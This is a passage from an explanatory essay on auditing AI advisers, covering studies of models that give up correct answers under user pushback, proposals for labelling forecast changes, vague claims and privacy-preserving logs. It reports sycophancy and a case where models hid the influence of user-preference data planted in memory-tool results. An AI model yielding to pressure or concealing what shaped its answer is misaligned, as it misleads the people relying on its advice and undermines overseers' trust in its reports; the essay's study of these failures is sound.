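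Current models are much firmer about facts. Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, tested eight models on 200 items. Each model first answered without hearing the user's opinion. The user then pushed a particular answer three times, in one of 13 styles such as plain repetition, appeals to authority and expressions of despair. On questions with a known answer, the pushed answer was always wrong. The table shows how often models endorsed that wrong answer at the end, excluding cases where they had endorsed it from the start.

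| Subject | Endorsed the pushed answer |
|---|---|
| Established facts | 1.3% |
| Puzzles where one clue refutes the answer | 6.4% |
| Exact values for unknowable quantities | 8.0% |
| Contested policies | 13.1% |
| Puzzles where it takes many clues | 29.7% |
| Personal choices | 77.0% |

Of the models that gave way, 84% first did so right after the first push. On the harder puzzles, models gave way in 35.5% of conversations about puzzles they couldn't solve and 3.5% of conversations about puzzles they could. Yang and colleagues ran these tests with the models' reasoning switched off. They also tested two of the models at maximum reasoning, and neither gave way on any puzzle. But more reasoning may help less with forecasts, because an adviser can't work out for certain what a city council will decide.

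Results on financial tasks were mixed. In *The Price of Agreement*, Zhao, Balagopalan and colleagues (2026) had models answer questions from company filings, then told them they were wrong and proposed an incorrect answer. Accuracy fell from 62% to 36% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 50% to 22% for Kimi K2 Thinking, but rose from 67% to 69% for GPT-5.2. The researchers, who work at the AI company Writer, call the drops "low to modest", but that understates the 26- and 28-point drops for Claude and Kimi.

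Pushback can also improve answers. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, asked a small model, Qwen3-4B, 1,000 multiple-choice questions and answered each reply with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" With room for a long reply, the model abandoned 13.6% of its right answers but corrected 43.2% of its wrong ones. It had started with 66% right, so its accuracy changed by

0.34 × 43.2% − 0.66 × 13.6% = +5.7 points.

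The benefit isn't guaranteed. With the same two rates, a model that started above 76% accuracy would have become less accurate. When Lee limited replies to 96 tokens (a few sentences), the model corrected only 12.3% of its wrong answers and its accuracy fell slightly. *Not One Belief* (2026) found that empty challenges turned right answers wrong without correcting wrong ones.

A platform therefore shouldn't automatically penalize changes that follow an objection, but it should label them separately. *Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) distinguishes between resisting pressure and responding to evidence, and a good adviser has to do both. The log could use four labels:

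| Label | What happened before the caterer's forecast changed |
|---|---|
| New evidence | The fire department objected to the festival |
| Evidence from the user | The caterer uploaded a letter from the city |
| Adviser's mistake | The adviser noticed it had read last year's rules |
| Objection only | The caterer said that 80% couldn't be right |

Without these labels, an adviser that gives in to every customer can seem to have predicted any outcome. Suppose it gives two customers a 50% chance of approval, then moves to 80% for the one who hopes for approval and 20% for the one who hopes for refusal. Whatever the city decides, the operator can point to a conversation in which the adviser gave that outcome an 80% chance. If the log keeps both revised forecasts, their average Brier score is 0.34, which is worse than the original answer's 0.25. The platform should publish the scores before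 and after objections so that customers can see whether arguing with the adviser makes its forecasts more or less accurate. Changes that only make an answer less certain need labels too, since *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) notes that a user's belief may turn a correct answer into an uncertain one.

The adviser shouldn't choose the label. In another test, Zhao and colleagues added information about the user's preferences to a memory tool's results, and this information conflicted with the right answer. On the harder of two sets of financial tasks, GPT-5.2 acknowledged the information's influence in 2% of cases and Claude Opus 4.5 in none.

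An auditor could instead replay the conversation with a fresh copy of the model, keeping any evidence the user supplied but removing the user's opinion. If the copy also moves to 20%, the evidence probably explains the change. *BASIL* (2025) uses a related method, comparing a model's probability when it is given no opinion, a third party's opinion or the user's opinion.

Small differences between the two versions can spoil this test. In *Hearsay or Fact?*, Jhang (2026) gave models the same information either as something they had learned or as something "someone said". In 13 of 15 setups, the "someone said" wording moved their estimates less, by 2 to 9 points. The copy also needs to be shown the adviser's first answer. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025), a model changed its answer 17.2% of the time when it was shown its first answer and 33.2%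 when it wasn't.

### Claims without a deadline

An adviser doesn't need to retract a claim that is vague enough to reinterpret. Suppose it says that a share price will rise "soon", and the price is equally likely to rise or fall by any given amount each month. A claim that the price will be higher at the end of next month has a 50% chance of being right. If the adviser can point to any month-end in the following year when the price was above its starting level, the chance is 84%, and it is the same for a claim that the price will fall.

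The adviser should therefore turn each claim into a precise forecasting question before the user acts on it. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), which generates forecasting questions automatically, requires each one to include the exact conditions for resolving it, the date and the source. "Soon" might become "at the close of trading on March 31, according to the stock exchange", and "will rise" might become "70% likely to be above $50". FINRA similarly requires brokerages to define each rating, including its time horizon and any benchmark, in a way that fits its plain meaning.

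If an adviser's claim is vague, people who don't know the outcome can decide what a reasonable user would have understood. Some claims will still be impossible to score, such as whether someone was right to forgive a friend. The platform should publish the share of claims that can't be scored, because otherwise an adviser could protect its record by being precise only when it is confident.

### Private conversations and who keeps the log

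Even a company with all the conversations often can't tell who relied on its advice. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues studied 1.5 million conversations with Claude, using a privacy-preserving tool that limited them to one conversation at a time. They usually couldn't see what users did next, though a few users mentioned that they regretted sending messages Claude had drafted.

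Asking users to report their decisions would help, but people who lost money are more likely to respond. Suppose 1,000 users act on an adviser's forecasts and half of them lose money. If 40% of those who lost money and 10% of the rest report back, 80% of the reports will be about losses. A platform can reduce this bias by asking a random sample of users, before the outcome is known, whether they have acted.

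Customer ratings are a poor way to judge this advice. Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with a moderate or severe potential to distort users' beliefs, values or actions got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

Checking a sample also makes replays cheaper. Ye and colleagues paid $3.90 for an updated forecast from GPT-5.5. At that price, replaying 100,000 disputed answers would cost $390,000. Replaying a random 500 of them would cost about $2,000 and give an estimate of how often the adviser gave in to pressure, with a margin of error of about 4 percentage points.

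The operator can keep the log most easily, but it also has the most to gain from altering it. Giving every conversation to an outside auditor would expose details of users' health and finances. The hashed log and signed receipts described earlier are a compromise. If each receipt includes the exact claim, the auditor can ask a sample of users for their receipts and check them against the log.

Users must also be able to delete their conversations, but an operator could exploit this by offering a refund to anyone who erases bad advice. To prevent this, the platform can keep the question, the probability and the dates and delete everything else. That works for a question about a city festival but not for one about a user's divorce, where the question alone could identify the person. The platform would have to delete that forecast completely and include it in a published count of deletions.
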